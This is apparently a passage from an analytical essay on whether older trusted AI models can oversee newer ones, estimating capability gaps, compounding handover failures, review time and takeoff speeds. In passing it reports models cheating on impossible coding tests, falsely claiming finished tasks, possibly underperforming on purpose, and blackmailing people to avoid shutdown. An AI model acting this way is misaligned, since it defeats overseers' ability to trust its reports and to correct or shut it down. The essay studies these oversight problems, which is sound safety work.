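They argue that stepwise supervision could fail even if no agent sabotages anything. A company can measure a model's capability directly, but it can't safely test whether a dangerous model would do serious harm by giving it the chance. It has to judge this from indirect tests, and people often get that kind of judgment wrong. Small capability steps are therefore necessary for stepwise supervision but not sufficient.

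Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people should try extremely hard to automate this research, though he accepts that the attempt could fail in many ways. He reasons that building superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of research, and that there may be very little time to do it.

### How far behind is the last trusted model?

A delay in trusting new models widens the gap that an overseer has to handle:

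capability gap = pace of progress × age of the last trusted model

At 14 ECI points a year, a nine-month delay produces a gap of 10.5 points, or five times the average step between record holders. The last column shows the gap if progress were twice as fast, which METR estimates is now the case at Anthropic.

| Age of the last trusted model | Gap at 14 points a year | In average record steps | Gap at 28 points a year |
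|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.7 | 7 |
| 6 months | 7 | 3.3 | 14 |
| 9 months | 10.5 | 5 | 21 |
| 12 months | 14 | 6.7 | 28 |

Actual gaps can be larger, because the top score jumps when a new record holder is released. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 14 points above o3-pro, the company's best model nine months earlier.

The age gap between an overseer and the model it supervises also includes training time, because supervision starts during training. Suppose a company releases a model in January, trusts it by April, and then uses it to supervise a training run that ends in July. The finished model is six months newer than its overseer, although the overseer took only three months to earn trust.

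How much a 10.5-point gap matters depends on how well the oversight method works between equally capable models. The gap is about 140 Elo points, using the rough conversion from Arena ratings. If ability helps both sides equally, an overseer that would succeed 97% of the time against an equally capable model would still succeed about 93% of the time against a model that much stronger, while one that would succeed half the time against an equal would fall to about 31%.

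The formula also gives a maximum age for the overseer. A critic helped a judge on the level of Opus 4.5 assess Opus 4.6, which was about 5 points stronger. If 5 points were the largest gap an overseer could handle, a company would need an overseer no more than 4.3 months old at the pace of 14 points a year. At twice that pace, the maximum age would be about two months. Nobody has shown that 5 points is the largest manageable gap, though, and it probably varies a lot by task.

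### Do errors build up over many handovers?

Frequent handovers to a new overseer keep each gap small but, as in the oversight games, add chances to fail. If every handover preserves the intended goals with probability 0.95, and the handovers are independent, the chance that ten of them all do so is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Anthropic beat its previous best on the ECI 11 times between February 2024 and June 2026. A company that handed over to each new best model at that rate would make ten handovers in about two years.

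The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption about the handovers | Chance that the goals are intact after ten |
|---|---|
| Independent, each 95% reliable | 60% |
| Independent, each 99% reliable | 90% |
| A 5% chance that the whole method is flawed, otherwise no failures | 95% |
| Independent, but the chance of failure starts at 5% and rises by one point each time | 37% |
| Independent, each 95% reliable, and each later handover repairs an inherited fault half the time | 91% |

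Independence isn't very plausible, because successive models share training data, methods and often the same reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent is safe. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how AI models behave, they provide little more evidence than one paper would, even though together they look convincing. Anthropic saw a mild version of this in its weak-to-strong experiment, where its automated researchers all quickly settled on similar ideas when they weren't given different starting points.

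Shared causes can make a chain safer than the simple calculation suggests, since a sound method may work at every step. But they also make errors harder to repair, because a later model tends to miss whatever an earlier one missed. Difficulty is also unlikely to stay constant. Bowkis and colleagues expect stronger agents to produce more complicated work and to have more ways of misbehaving.

There is good evidence that people can correct faults between generations, at least in today's models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests and that most early reasoning models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training data to reduce the blackmail, which almost disappeared from the company's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. In August 2026, Anthropic found that automated researchers' best method for reducing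 deception worked better than ideas from experienced human researchers.

Other faults have lasted longer. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished a task in 29% of samples. Developers knew about these faults because people could see that the tasks were impossible or unfinished. The 91% in the table depends on someone noticing half of the inherited faults at every handover, which becomes less plausible once no person can follow the work.

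Errors also have to be corrected in time. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, but the mistake did little harm before later experiments corrected it. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an assessment of an AI model is too optimistic, the model may already be in use before anyone finds the mistake.

### Is there enough time to check each model?

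Routine tests currently fit between releases, but deeper investigations often don't.

| Event | Days |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's alignment review before wide internal use of Mythos Preview | 1 |
| METR's measurement of one model's time horizon | at least 7 to 14 |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 12 |
| Average time between ECI records since o1-mini | 53 |
| Average time between Anthropic's own bests | 76 |
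| METR's assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic | 78 |

METR's assessment shows how long a careful outside investigation can last, even with inside access. It covered a whole company rather than one model, so it doesn't directly measure how long a safety check takes. Companies can test several models at once, so a 78-day investigation doesn't have to delay every release, but the model under investigation may no longer be the strongest when the results arrive.

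Rare failures take the most work to find. If a model fails seriously on one task in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A busy company could collect that many in a few days, but one person spending five minutes on each would need 2,500 hours to review them. An AI reviewer could work far faster, but it might not recognise the failure.

METR used this kind of AI help in 2025 to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) warns that extending the approach to rapidly improving models will take considerable work.

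Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, says at every stage safety work must either outpace capability progress or hold it back. On that view, a company that can't check its models fast enough has to train and release them more slowly. Otherwise, it will probably have less time to check each step. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to double or triple the pace of progress, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. If steps stayed the same size, the 53 days between records would fall to between 18 and 27.

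### Does judgment improve as fast as checkable work?

The calculations so far treat capability as a single number, but METR's few judgment tasks suggest that models are much weaker at work that needs an expert's opinion than at work a program can check. If an overseer's judgment improved by 7 points a year while models' checkable skills improved by 14, the overseer's judgment would fall another 7 points behind every year, even if the company trusted each new model immediately. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured judgment on the same scale.

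*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives some idea of how uneven progress has been. It replaces the ECI's single scale with four and compares models with groups of people. Models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, and in summer 2026 they were reaching the level of skilled generalists at agentic work. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person but not experts. A straight-line trend would take them past the best human groups in 2027 or 2028, but some runs of the statistical model shifted the dates by months or years.

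None of those scales measures whether a model can tell a correct safety argument from one that is only convincing. Good overseers also learn from their mistakes. Epoch AI's newsletter reported in July 2026 that models struggled to do this on a test based on a complex board game.

Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers, even though its oversight research concentrated on them. He thinks researchers can work around this by turning parts of alignment into measurable tasks, letting models try many ideas and keep the best, and having them repeat important results many times. Choosing what to investigate takes little of his team's time, so automating everything else would still help a lot.

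A reader of Leike's essay objects that judgment is not a separate stage of research. A model that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which patterns to mention. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A person would be unlikely to make that mistake, and a reviewer who expects human mistakes might not look for it.

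Christiano would answer that checking is much easier than generating in almost every field, so an overseer can do its job with weaker judgment than the model it supervises. This is true of a proof or a program with good tests, but it is less clear for alignment, where the result may not show whether the work was right. A comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts this with capabilities research, where companies can ultimately judge the work by measures such as revenue and can try again after a failure.

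### What would each side have predicted?

Christiano's view fits most of what happened from 2023 to 2026. Record-holding models stayed within about 2 ECI points of a straight line from late 2024 to mid-2026. Models also began to speed up AI research while people still directed it. Christiano had criticised Yudkowsky for expecting extremely fast self-improvement to come before superhuman work in other fields, and models did produce groundbreaking mathematics before any company had a fully automated AI researcher. The jump to reasoning models fits Christiano's view less well, but it added less than a year of progress at the old pace, which is tiny compared with the jump Yudkowsky expects.

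Their disagreement about economic growth is still open, since world output has not doubled in either four years or one.

Yudkowsky's view is compatible with nearly all of this. He expected growth to look ordinary until AI crossed a threshold, and he wrote in 2021 that people would always be able to find earlier systems that foreshadowed the dangerous one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains his position that progress can look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. GPT-6 Astra is a small example of the pattern he worries about, because it improved sharply at solving problems without written reasoning while its ECI score was ordinary.

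The smooth record is therefore only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Suppose, for illustration, that a record this smooth had a 90% chance if Christiano was right and a 70% chance if Yudkowsky was. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely should now think Christiano's is 56% likely. The update would be large only if a smooth few years were much less likely on Yudkowsky's view than on Christiano's.

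Soares tried to say in advance what would change his mind. A better scientific understanding of intelligence would count, and perhaps so would models passing certain capability thresholds without trouble, but he didn't say which thresholds. A model that answers moral questions well wouldn't count, because he expects models to improve on such tests before the sharp left turn. He concedes that this leaves sceptics without much warning they would accept. It also means that the record gives his theory little support, even if it doesn't refute it.

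### How far can the trend be extended?

Even a smooth trend can be too steep for stepwise supervision. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. In the model of AI progress it describes, Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. An overseer that was nine months old would be out of date by about a quarter of that period.

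The record also includes one jump in 17 record steps, counting the arrival of reasoning models as a single jump. If each future step has the same 1-in-17 chance of being a jump, there is about a 64% chance of at least one more in the next 17 steps, which would take about two and a half years at the recent pace. One jump is far too little evidence to estimate how often they happen, but it is enough to make it a poor assumption that there will be no more.

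A bigger problem is that the process behind the trend is changing. In *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, one participant argues that developers gain experience with each generation without taking steps that are too large, but admits that AI improving itself, especially with no human involved, could "blow up this argument". Another replies with what he calls an uncharitable rephrasing of the argument, that there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet.

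Davidson breaks the feedback into three links. More capable models do more research, more research labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the ECI produced a large increase in useful research labour. But he concludes that whether progress keeps accelerating after full automation "could go either way", partly because computing power could still run short.

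A few years of data may not show whether progress is speeding up. Suppose a 14-point gain takes twelve months, and each later gain of that size takes 10% less time than the last. After three years, the best model would be only about 6 points above a steady trend, little more than one unusually strong release could add. The tenth gain would take less than five months, and a nine-month-old overseer would then be about 26 points behind the best model, compared with 10.5 on the steady trend.

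Past success with supervision may be just as hard to extend. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes might leave little margin for error if the methods suddenly fail. Each success gives a company a reason to hand more of the work to AI, so by the time a method stops working, people may be doing too little of the checking to notice.
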